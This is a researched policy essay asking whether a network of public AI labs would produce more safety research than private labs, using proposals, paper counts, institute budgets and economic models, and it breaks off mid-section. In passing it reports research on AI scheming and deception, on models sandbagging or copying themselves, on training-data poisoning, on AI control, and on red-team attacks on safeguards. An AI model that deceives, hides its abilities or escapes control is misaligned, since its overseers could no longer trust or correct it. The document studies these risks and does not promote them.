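# Would a Federated Network of Public AI Labs Produce More Safety Research Than Private Labs?

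## What a federated network of public AI labs would be

A federated network of public AI labs is a group of government-funded research organizations that study or build artificial intelligence, keep their own managers and funders, and share some of their goals, facilities, standards or results. The European Union has begun a small one, and several researchers and think tanks have proposed much larger projects. Most proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines alone.

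Supporters want such labs for economic growth, independence from foreign suppliers and safety, among other reasons. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ many of the people who study how those systems could do harm. A company has little commercial reason to pay for research that helps its rivals as much as itself. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that companies might therefore neglect work such as benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. A publicly funded lab could do this work without needing a customer for it.

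The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, claimed in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that the AI industry spends about 2 percent of its research and development budget on safety, while other industries spend 50 to 90 percent. The comparison is loose. It rests on an earlier paper by the same think tank, and in industries such as pharmaceuticals the law requires safety trials before a company can sell a product.

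Chatham House also reports an opposing concern, that the best safety research may happen alongside the people building the newest models, and that a separate public institution would take researchers away from them. Whether a public network would produce more safety research than private labs is therefore an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the network is, what job it has, and what "more" means.

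### Terms

A public lab is a research organization that gets most of its money from government and answers to government. Civil servants, a contractor, a university or a treaty body may run it. Public money alone does not make a lab public. In July, SPRIND (2026), Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams from five European countries to build AI labs that can compete with American and Chinese labs. Each team can receive up to €26.5 million from a €125 million program, and the agency takes no equity. These labs start on public money but need not answer to the state afterwards.

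In a federated network, each lab could keep operating if the others closed. A single lab with branch offices is not a federation, because one head office sets the budget and the program. CERN is one laboratory with many paying members, so a faithful copy of it would not be a federated network.

Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and safeguards against misuse. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some authors instead define frontier models by computing power, which is easier for a regulator to measure.

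### Legal forms

A civil-service institute is part of a ministry, and its staff are government employees. Examples include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing unit, long known as CAISI. Ministers can set up or redirect such a body quickly. The British and American institutes each began as an "AI Safety Institute"; the British one has since changed its name once and the American one twice.

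At a contractor-run national lab, the government owns the site and funds the lab, while a university or company manages the work and employs the staff. Most US Department of Energy labs operate this way, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. These labs don't have to follow civil-service pay scales, but the government still decides what they are for.

Several states create a treaty organization by signing a convention, which makes it a separate legal entity and obliges its members to fund it. CERN's council has two delegates from each member state, one representing the government and one representing the country's scientists, and each state has one vote. Chatham House argues that this gives CERN protection from political pressure that no national lab can match.

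A grant-funded network needs no new institution. A funder pays a consortium of existing universities and institutes to work together for a few years, and everyone keeps their current employer. According to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the EU has already spent more than €100 million on nine such Networks of Excellence in AI. This is the cheapest form to start, but the funder has the least control over it once the grant ends.

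### The proposals

The most detailed European plan, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years. It would have two tracks. In the first, researchers would work side by side under tight security at an in-house hub. In the second, modeled on the US defense research agency DARPA (originally ARPA), program directors would pick a problem, pay outside teams to work on it for a fixed period, and move the money if the work stalled. Members would include the EU countries and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that lets the EU and its partners run a research program together.

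Safety is a large part of this plan, but not all of it. The plan lists interpretability and reliability first among its research areas, followed by scaling promising methods into cutting-edge systems, building applications, and designing hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy from its first day. The Centre for Future Generations advised the Commission to start with a heavy investment in trustworthiness and move most of the portfolio to applications as that problem is solved. On that schedule, the share of money going to safety would fall over time by design.

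The EU has started a far smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). It is a "virtual institute" that pools money, computing time and researchers without putting them in one building. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) introduced it as a "CERN for AI". The European Commission gave the pilot €108 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, and set aside up to €600 million more to secure computing time for scientists and startups. The plan from the Centre for Future Generations would cost about three hundred times the pilot's grant money, or more than forty times the grant and computing money combined.

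RAISE has two parts. "AI in science" helps researchers in fields such as materials science use AI, and "science for AI" studies AI itself. Any safety research would mostly belong to the second part, where the Commission wants to include a European Network of Frontier AI Labs. Under the pilot call, described in *Apply AI* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, established AI institutes would work together as a distributed "European AI Institute", sharing research projects and jointly supervising doctoral students. This would be a federated network in the full sense, but a small one, with a budget of €17 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI*, a listing of the same call. The call covers fundamental AI research and reserves no share for safety, although the Commission's strategy includes "robust, safe and trustworthy" AI among the aims of RAISE as a whole.

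In late 2026 RAISE is still at an early stage. The Commission was recruiting its academic advisory board until September 4, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that in October the Commission opened three online platforms and announced in-kind pledges from Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others. Such pledges can include computing capacity and access to advanced models, so RAISE may rely on private suppliers for some time, even though it is meant partly to reduce Europe's dependence on them. Its future beyond the pilot depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the whole of the next research program, and seven university associations are asking for at least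 €200 billion, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026).

An older European proposal comes closer to a federation of equals. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) dates from 2018. Its founders, including the computer scientist Holger Hoos, called for a network of research centers across the continent around a central hub with computing power comparable to that of a large technology company. CLAIRE is an association of existing labs and research groups, and it does not have the money to carry out that plan.

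Two further proposals aim directly at the frontier. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, describes a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, that would pool the AI work of many countries and companies. The partners would first make chips and data centers secure enough that nobody could steal a model, then work together on safety, and only then push capabilities well beyond the human level. Brundage argues for pooling because the best safety engineer in the world now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. He also argues that a project with a long lead could slow down when a safety problem turned up, which is hard for companies in a close race. He has doubts about the idea, which he says lacks a detailed plan that would suit the interests of the companies and governments it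 needs.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allied countries paid different shares for different levels of access, though he notes that the program became notorious for delays and overruns. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on safety and last on feasibility, while the private project ranks last on safety and first on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, not measurements. They also assume that frontier models will keep needing ever larger clusters of chips, and Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if better algorithms could substitute for more chips.

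Brundage's project and Belfield's would each gather frontier development into one effort, and neither has to be federated. A member lab that had to hand over its main work would keep little of its independence.

### Three jobs

These proposals ask public labs to do different things, and the differences matter more for safety research than the legal form does.

One job is testing companies' models. A testing lab needs access to a model, often before release, and staff who know how to probe it, but it does not need its own giant data center. Demand for this work is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Testing counts as safety research when it yields methods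 or findings that others can use, while running a known test on another model is closer to inspection.

Another job is to do safety research or pay others to do it. Such a lab can study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or work on theory and tools. For some questions it needs the newest systems and has to ask the companies for access. Chatham House expects a safety-focused public institution to face this problem, since it would be unlikely to control the most capable models.

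Building frontier models would remove that dependence. Researchers could observe a model throughout training and change the process to see what happens. But the cost would be enormous, and most of the money would go to chips, electricity and engineers working to make the model more capable. A public frontier lab would also add another competitor unless the existing projects joined it, as Brundage and Belfield intend.

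### Three readings of "more"

"More safety research" can mean that the network produces more in total than the companies do. Size matters a great deal in that comparison.

"More safety research" can also mean more research per unit of money. A minister with a fixed sum to spend may care most about this measure, but the result depends on which money one counts. A company's budget pays for products and training runs as well as research, so dividing its safety findings by the whole budget makes it look very inefficient, and dividing them by its safety spending alone makes it look less so.

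Producing more safety research can also mean adding research that would not otherwise exist, which is the meaning that matters to anyone who cares about safety rather than who gets the credit. If a public lab hires ten researchers from a company's safety team and they continue the same projects, the public lab's output rises but the world's total does not.

A short formula expresses it:

net gain = B × s × p × r − D

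B is the network's yearly budget. The safety share, s, is the fraction of that budget spent on safety research. Productivity, p, is the number of useful safety findings per unit of money spent on safety research. The released share, r, is the fraction of those findings that reaches people outside the lab who can use them. Displaced work, D, is the number of usable findings lost elsewhere because staff or money moved to the public network.

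Total output is B × s × p × r, and output per unit of budget is s × p × r. Only total output minus D measures the research that would not otherwise have existed.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies with a combined budget of €50 billion release 300 useful safety findings a year, and governments then open one of two networks. The research network has €1 billion and spends 40 percent of it, or €400 million, on safety. It produces one finding for every €2 million, for a total of 200, and releases three quarters of them. The model-building network has ten times the budget but spends only 5 percent of it on safety. Its researchers are a little more productive because they can study their own frontier model, but security rules prevent the release of half their findings. This network also hires far more people away from the companies.

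| | Research network | Model-building network |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (B) | €1 billion | €10 billion |
| Safety share (s) | 40% | 5% |
| Findings per €1 million of safety spending (p) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Released share (r) | 75% | 50% |
| Released findings | 150 | 150 |
| Displaced work (D) | 60 | 180 |
| Net gain | +90 | −30 |
| Findings companies still release | 240 | 120 |

The research network releases fewer findings than the companies do, 150 against 240, but far more per euro of budget, with 150 findings per billion euros against fewer than five. If the companies spend €1 billion of their €50 billion on safety, the network's lead per euro of safety spending is much smaller, at about 0.38 findings per million euros against 0.24. The world ends up with 90 findings it would not otherwise have had.

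The model-building network produces 150 findings to the companies' 120, and more per unit of budget. But there are 30 fewer findings overall than before, because the network gained its lead by hiring away the companies' safety researchers.

The formula simplifies real cases. It uses average productivity, but the second hundred million euros will probably buy less research than the first. Findings also differ hugely in value. The factors affect one another too. For example, tighter security may make a company more willing to share its model, which raises p, but then prevent the lab from publishing what it learns, which lowers r. The formula also leaves out any danger that a new frontier lab would create.

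The proposals rely on different variables. The Centre for Future Generations assumes a large B and, at least in the early years, a high s. Brundage's case for pooling experts is a claim about p, while his suggestion that the project might compartmentalize some technical secrets could lower r. According to Chatham House, Hoos hopes a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. That would raise p, but it would also raise D if the talent came from the companies' own safety teams.

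## Who produces safety research now, and how it is counted

Companies, universities, charities and government institutes all produce AI safety research, and nobody keeps a complete record of it. Researchers have counted conference papers, the output of selected institutions, and posts on company websites. These counts give different answers about who produces the most, mainly because each leaves out a different part of the field.

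### Conference papers

Machine-learning researchers present much of their work at three yearly conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onward, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety.

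In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences in a similar way, adding meetings on language processing and AI ethics, to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Their first pass kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, and their second dropped those that touched on these topics only in passing. None of the 2,182 safety papers they found named a Black community.

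| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | – |

The two counts give similar shares, but they are not independent. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply more than half the papers in the larger set, and both counts relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro reran samples of their work with a model from a different family. Its results matched 98 percent of the first-pass decisions to keep or drop a paper and 85 percent of the second-pass decisions. Most papers survived the second pass, so chance alone would produce much of the agreement there.

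The growth is too large for sorting errors to explain, but it is less clear who is behind it. A further search of the full texts in the three-conference set for the names of known safety organizations, training programs and funders confirmed a link in about 600 of some 2,300 papers. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal that works with several universities, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42.

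Mila's small lead over Google DeepMind means very little, because the two were counted under different rules. A company got credit for leading a paper only if its own people had led the work, while Mila could get credit for papers its members had only co-written or mentored. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers in all, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no two of these companies shared a paper, the three would account for only about a tenth of the safety papers.

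Philanthropy also supports much of this research. Authors thanked the foundation Open Philanthropy for funding in 120 papers, more than any of the three companies appears on. Some of that money went to people at universities and some to independent programs, so a comparison of public and private labs leaves out a third source of safety research.

Most of the growth, though, has come from people with no visible tie to the organized safety field. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had a link to any organization or funder on the list. The rest presumably came largely from ordinary university groups, along with companies not on the list. Governments pay for much university research, but a search for safety organizations cannot measure how much public money went into these papers.

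Conference counts also favor universities over companies and government institutes. They leave out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. University researchers need conference papers for their careers, but companies and government institutes can publish reports on their own websites instead, and often do.

The gap is probably widest for the most serious risks. Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper one main topic, and only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent, fell under the four topics most closely tied to catastrophe. Fourteen dealt with scheming and deception by AI systems, eleven with tests for dangerous capabilities, two with control (keeping a system in check even if it works against its operators) and one with biological risk. In the three-conference count, the same four labels cover 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3 percent.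 The share is small in both counts, but the two projects divided topics differently and covered different years, so the true figure depends heavily on definitions.

These percentages understate the work that bears on catastrophic risk. Interpretability accounts for 761 of the papers Silva and Oduro counted, and it could help people catch a model deceiving its users. The government institutes and the companies' own safety teams also have testing for dangerous capabilities as a main job, and they often publish the results as reports, so a count of conference papers will miss much of what a public testing lab does.

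### Universities against companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups directly. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model identified 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability". This category is broader than the one used in the conference counts because it includes bias, privacy and the effects of products already on the market.

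Many papers have authors from several places, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this measure, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255.

The same table lists 3,140 university papers and 1,272 company papers as "all generative AI", but these totals leave out the safety papers. In the unweighted counts, the "all" rows add up to 8,261, and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives the full 9,439. With safety papers included, the weighted totals are 3,578 for universities and 1,527 for companies, so the safety shares are 12 percent and 17 percent. Dividing by the table's totals would overstate them as 14 percent and 20 percent.

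The universities publish more safety papers because they publish more of everything. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford alone account for 1,706 of the weighted papers, more than all five companies combined. Safety makes up a larger share of the companies' published work, which may mean that they care more about it, but may also reflect what they choose not to publish. If a company finishes 10 safety papers and 90 others in a year, but releases all 10 safety papers and only 50 of the rest, safety is 17 percent of its published papers and only 10 percent of those it finished. Strauss and colleagues found signs of such withholding. They note that published research fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

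Company papers are also cited far more often. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The real gap is probably wider, because the data leave out the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's paper on training language models with human feedback. Citations are a poor measure of usefulness, though. Other researchers may cite a company's paper because it describes a model that millions of people use.

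The two groups also study different things. Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities do most of the work on bias. Companies publish very little on some of the harms that products can do once people use them. Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation, 53 and 9 on medical uses, and 16 and 6 on persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some papers, but the gaps on misinformation and medical uses are much wider than the universities' general lead of a little over two to one. Leaving these subjects out of a count would make the companies look stronger.

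### Are universities public?

Whether the public or private side produces more safety research depends on which universities count as public. If all six do, because governments fund much of their research, the public side leads by 438 safety papers to 255. But Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford are private institutions, and only Berkeley and the University of Washington are state universities. Those two produced 854 of the group's 3,578 weighted papers. If 12 percent of their papers were on safety, as in the whole group, they would have about 105 safety papers, and the companies would lead with 255.

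Under the first section's definition of a public lab, even a state university would usually not count, because its researchers mostly choose their own subjects, whoever pays. The sample contains no government labs, so under this definition it cannot settle whether public labs produce more safety research than private ones.

The right choice depends on the kind of network. For a grant-funded network such as the European Union's Networks of Excellence, the universities' record is a fair guide to what the money would buy. It is a much weaker guide to what a civil-service institute or a national laboratory would produce, because managers there can tell staff what to work on.

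### What companies put on their websites

Counting the research that companies list on their own websites includes work that never went to a conference. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. He used a language model to estimate, from the title alone, how likely each item was to be about safety, and then estimated how the safety share changed over time. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised him, given Anthropic's reputation as the company most concerned with safety.

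The trend at Anthropic may well result from which pages were counted. In the comments on Finke's post, one reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Another noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots and is free to publish it, which lowers its safety share. The samples are also small, so the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. The safety shares are hard to compare because a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a list of papers.

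A more basic problem, according to one commenter, is that publication counts can't show the number of interest, the fraction of work on frontier models that goes to safety, because companies seldom publish research that makes those models more capable. Counting preprints instead of blog posts, as Finke suggests for a better version, would not solve this.

### The 2 percent claim

The Centre for Future Generations' 2 percent figure for the industry's safety research is a share of spending, so counting papers cannot confirm it. A firm figure would require project-by-project accounts from the companies and a rule for deciding which projects count as safety research.

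That rule would be hard to write. Training a model on human feedback can make it less harmful and also easier to sell. Guarding a model against theft protects both the public and the company's investment. A rule that excluded both kinds of work could produce a share several times smaller than one that included them.

Readers can also easily mistake a share of papers for a share of money. Safety made up 1.5 percent of accepted papers at the three big conferences in 2023 and 4.2 percent in 2024, so "about 2 percent" would have been a fair description of the published literature around that time. By 2026 the share had reached 8.3 percent. These shares are a poor guide to spending, because a company may spend a very large sum on a training run and publish a single report about it, while a few people with an open-weight model can write several interpretability papers. Safety could therefore account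 for 17 percent of the companies' published papers and 2 percent of their spending.

In the formula from the first section, the 2 percent is an estimate of s for the companies. It is plausible but unconfirmed, so a case for public labs should still hold if the true figure is several times higher.

### The UK institute

The resources of government institutes are easier to study than those of companies, because the institutes publish their budgets. The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, so it roughly tripled its technical staff in about two years. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. Its annual funding is several times the entire €17 million budget of the European Union's planned distributed institute.

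By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its director, Adam Beaumont. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also describes work beyond routine testing. Staff looked for ways to catch "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself. They ran a study of how AI persuades people, with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. With Anthropic, they studied data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and found that even a tiny amount can affect the resulting model.

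The institute's most widely useful product may be Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running tests on language models. It handles the prompts, lets the model use tools, and can have another model grade the answers. The institute released it in April 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made tests, along with related tools for cybersecurity and for research on AI control. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. A paper count leaves them out, although a toolkit that saves hundreds of researchers a month of work may do more for safety than many papers.

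Several of these results are hard to assign to the public or the private side. The poisoning study was joint work with a company. In another project, the institute attacked the biological-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found dozens of weaknesses, which helped the companies make repairs. The companies could have done some of this alone, but they might have been less willing to look for embarrassing faults. An accurate count would credit the institute with only part of the result.

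The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project has awarded a first round of 60 grants in eight countries, according to Granted AI, a website about research funding. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded about one in thirteen. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing time and advice from the institute's staff. If the whole £27 million fund went to this first round, the average grant would be £450,000.

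That fund's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division, along with British research funders and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The project is the closest existing thing to a small international network for safety research, with one public body choosing the work. It also shows that qualified researchers are seeking more money than is available, though some of the rejected proposals will have been weak.

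### The US center

The American counterpart is much smaller. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters uses in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports that the center's basic budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, quotes Congress as providing "up to" $10 million, so the center could receive less. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, so the center's budget is only part of US government spending in this area.

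The center also had a $10 million loan from a federal modernization fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Counting half of it brings the 2026 budget to about $15 million, the total IFP, a Washington think tank, uses. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing or grants. The center's technical staff is therefore probably smaller than that, and certainly far smaller than Britain's.

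Its published output includes two joint pre-release tests with the British institute in late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. It has since stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. A count of papers or reports would now include almost nothing from it, even if its staff are still testing models for the government.

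Not all of the center's work is safety research, either. It also follows Chinese AI development, advises other agencies and promotes American technical standards abroad. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The plan's four main lines of work would cost $52 million before overheads, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the part closest to safety research. On these figures, s would be well below 100 percent even for a government body whose purpose is to examine AI.

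### Comparing the two budgets

The gap between the two institutes depends on whether the American figure includes the loan. Britain spends about six times as much as the United States if the loan is included, and about nine times as much if it is not. These ratios convert the British institute's £66 million to about $89 million, at the rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026 to convert £120 million to $161 million. With the pound at $1.25, the ratio without the loan would be about eight to one.

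Six to one is the better figure for fiscal 2026 because the center could spend the loan as well as its appropriation. Nine to one better describes the lasting commitment, since the loan is temporary. The ratio could soon fall, as the administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027 and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has said the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

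Britain is also raising its spending, but much of the new money is not for safety research. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cited £500 million from the October budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the institute, separately from the money for cybersecurity and biosecurity. If that sum is part of the £500 million, the institute gets about a quarter of the total.

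The Treasury did not say in its announcement how many years the £120 million will cover. If it is spread over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise from £66 million to £106 million (about $142 million), about five times the $27 million that the US administration has requested for its own center.

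## What leads companies and governments to pay for safety work

Managers pay for safety research when they expect it to help the company or when they care about the result for its own sake. Ministers and legislators decide whether governments pay for it. Economists have argued since about 1960 that companies left to themselves will do too little research of this kind. Governments do not necessarily do better, as public labs have a mixed record.

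### Research that mostly benefits other people

The argument comes from two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson made it for basic science in 1959, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) extended it to invention in general. Arrow gave three reasons why companies underinvest in research. Research is risky, and nobody can insure a company against failure without weakening its incentive to succeed. Research produces information, which rivals can copy cheaply once they see it. Any number of people can use a finding at no extra cost, so charging for it stops some of them from using it.

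Patents solve only part of the problem. If a company's tests show that a certain metal resists heat, a rival may then test similar metals, and no workable patent law could make the rival pay for the hint. Selling the information privately is also hard, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

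Much safety research benefits people who did not pay for it. For example, a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities would help every company that trains models and everyone those models might harm. The company that paid for the work would receive only part of that benefit.

A simple model shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose that spending x euros on safety research produces benefits worth 2k√x to society as a whole, where k measures how productive the research is. Each extra euro then adds k/√x in benefits, which shrinks as spending grows. The best amount for society is x = k², where an extra euro of spending adds exactly one euro of benefits. A company that captures only a fraction α of the benefits stops when αk/√x falls to one euro, so it spends α²k². If it captures half of the benefits, it spends a quarter of the amount that is best for society.

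| Share of benefits the company captures (α) | Its spending, compared with the best level | Benefits minus costs, compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |

The loss to society is smaller than the gap in spending, because the first euros spent go to the most valuable research. A company that captures half of the benefits of its research still delivers three quarters of the possible gain. The serious losses are in research where a company can capture very little of the benefit, and a public lab should look there first for projects.

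Adding companies does not raise spending to the best level. If two companies each capture a quarter of the benefits and both can use every finding, they will stop increasing their spending when the total reaches a sixteenth of the best level. A single company that captured half the benefits would spend four times as much as the two combined.

Public money can also replace private money. Suppose a company would have spent €100 million on a line of research, and a government then pays for €60 million of the same work. In the model, the company cuts its spending to €40 million and the total stays at €100 million. This is an extreme case of displaced work, the D in the first section's formula. Actual displacement is probably smaller, since public labs and companies rarely do identical work.

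Governments face the same temptation to let others pay, because the benefits of safety research cross borders. If two countries each receive half of the benefits and act separately, total spending again reaches only a quarter of the best level. If they agree to split the bill, both prefer the best level. This is the economic case for a jointly funded network, but it is a weaker guide to what governments do. *R and D is a huge externality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a large economy such as the United States keeps much of the value of its research. By that reasoning, the United States should spend the most on AI safety and smaller countries should rely on it. Instead, Britain gives its institute about six times what the United States gives its center.

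The same essay raises a puzzle for the theory. If companies capture so little of the benefit of research and development, it is odd that private spending on it is about $463 billion a year, compared with $138 billion from the public sector. Much of the private money probably goes into developing products that the company itself will sell, where α is high. The theory is therefore better at predicting which research companies will neglect than how much they will spend in total.

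In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) later came to think that he and Arrow had relied too heavily on market failure to explain public research. Evidence that companies do a job badly does not show how well a public lab would do it. Nelson still held that universities and public labs are usually better places for basic research, because they are more used to publishing what they find.

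Arrow had seen some of this difficulty. A government that pays for research has to decide how much to spend and how to make sure the money is well used, and it has no profits to guide it. He cited the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments avoid risky projects and centralize too much. Hitch gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft makers built prototypes at their own expense and the Army bought the best one. By the 1950s the Air Force usually chose a company based on drawings and paid that company's costs, so the competition ended before anyone had built a plane.

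### Why a company might pay anyway

The simplest reply to the public-goods argument is that unsafe models sell badly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes this incentive for one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build services on it. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency, not the model provider, bears the cost of such accidents. But the provider still gains from making the model safer, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider can negotiate a higher fee.

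In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the gain from its work. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a very strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

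This is a reason to expect companies to fund some safety work without public help. It applies to frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The provider underfunds the kind of safety training that helps every user of the model, so some public-goods problem remains even in this favorable case.

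Liability gives companies a weak incentive to reduce the largest risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if an accident causes damage worth ten times as much as the company, it would pay for at most a tenth of the harm. Victims may also be unable to prove which model caused the accident.

Founders' motives can also bring safety spending closer to the best level. Suppose a company captures half of the benefits of its safety work, and its leaders value each euro of the other half at 50 cents. They will then act as if the company captured 75 percent, and spend 56 percent of the best level instead of 25 percent. Founders of several leading AI companies gave safety as a reason for starting them. But founders can leave or change their minds, and their investors may not share the motive.

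Some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also make products better. This raises α, but only for those methods. It may help explain why Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish a lot of research on alignment and very little on misinformation or medical uses. A company can have a large safety budget and still neglect subjects that bring it no return.

Rivalry between companies, by contrast, weakens the incentive to pay for safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to go fast into impatience, the danger that each lab imposes on everyone else, and the prize for finishing first. It builds on earlier models in which a valuable first place weakens the incentive to be careful and splitting an industry among more competitors moves resources from safety to speed. Those results are a reason for caution about any public lab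 that would join the race as another competitor.

### How a lab divides its computing power

A chip running a safety experiment cannot train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. It could come from customers, who would get less service, or from research to make models more capable.

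In Gan's baseline, the lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Over 18 months, it progresses from a model that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. The baseline assumes a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as his own estimate. He also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance.

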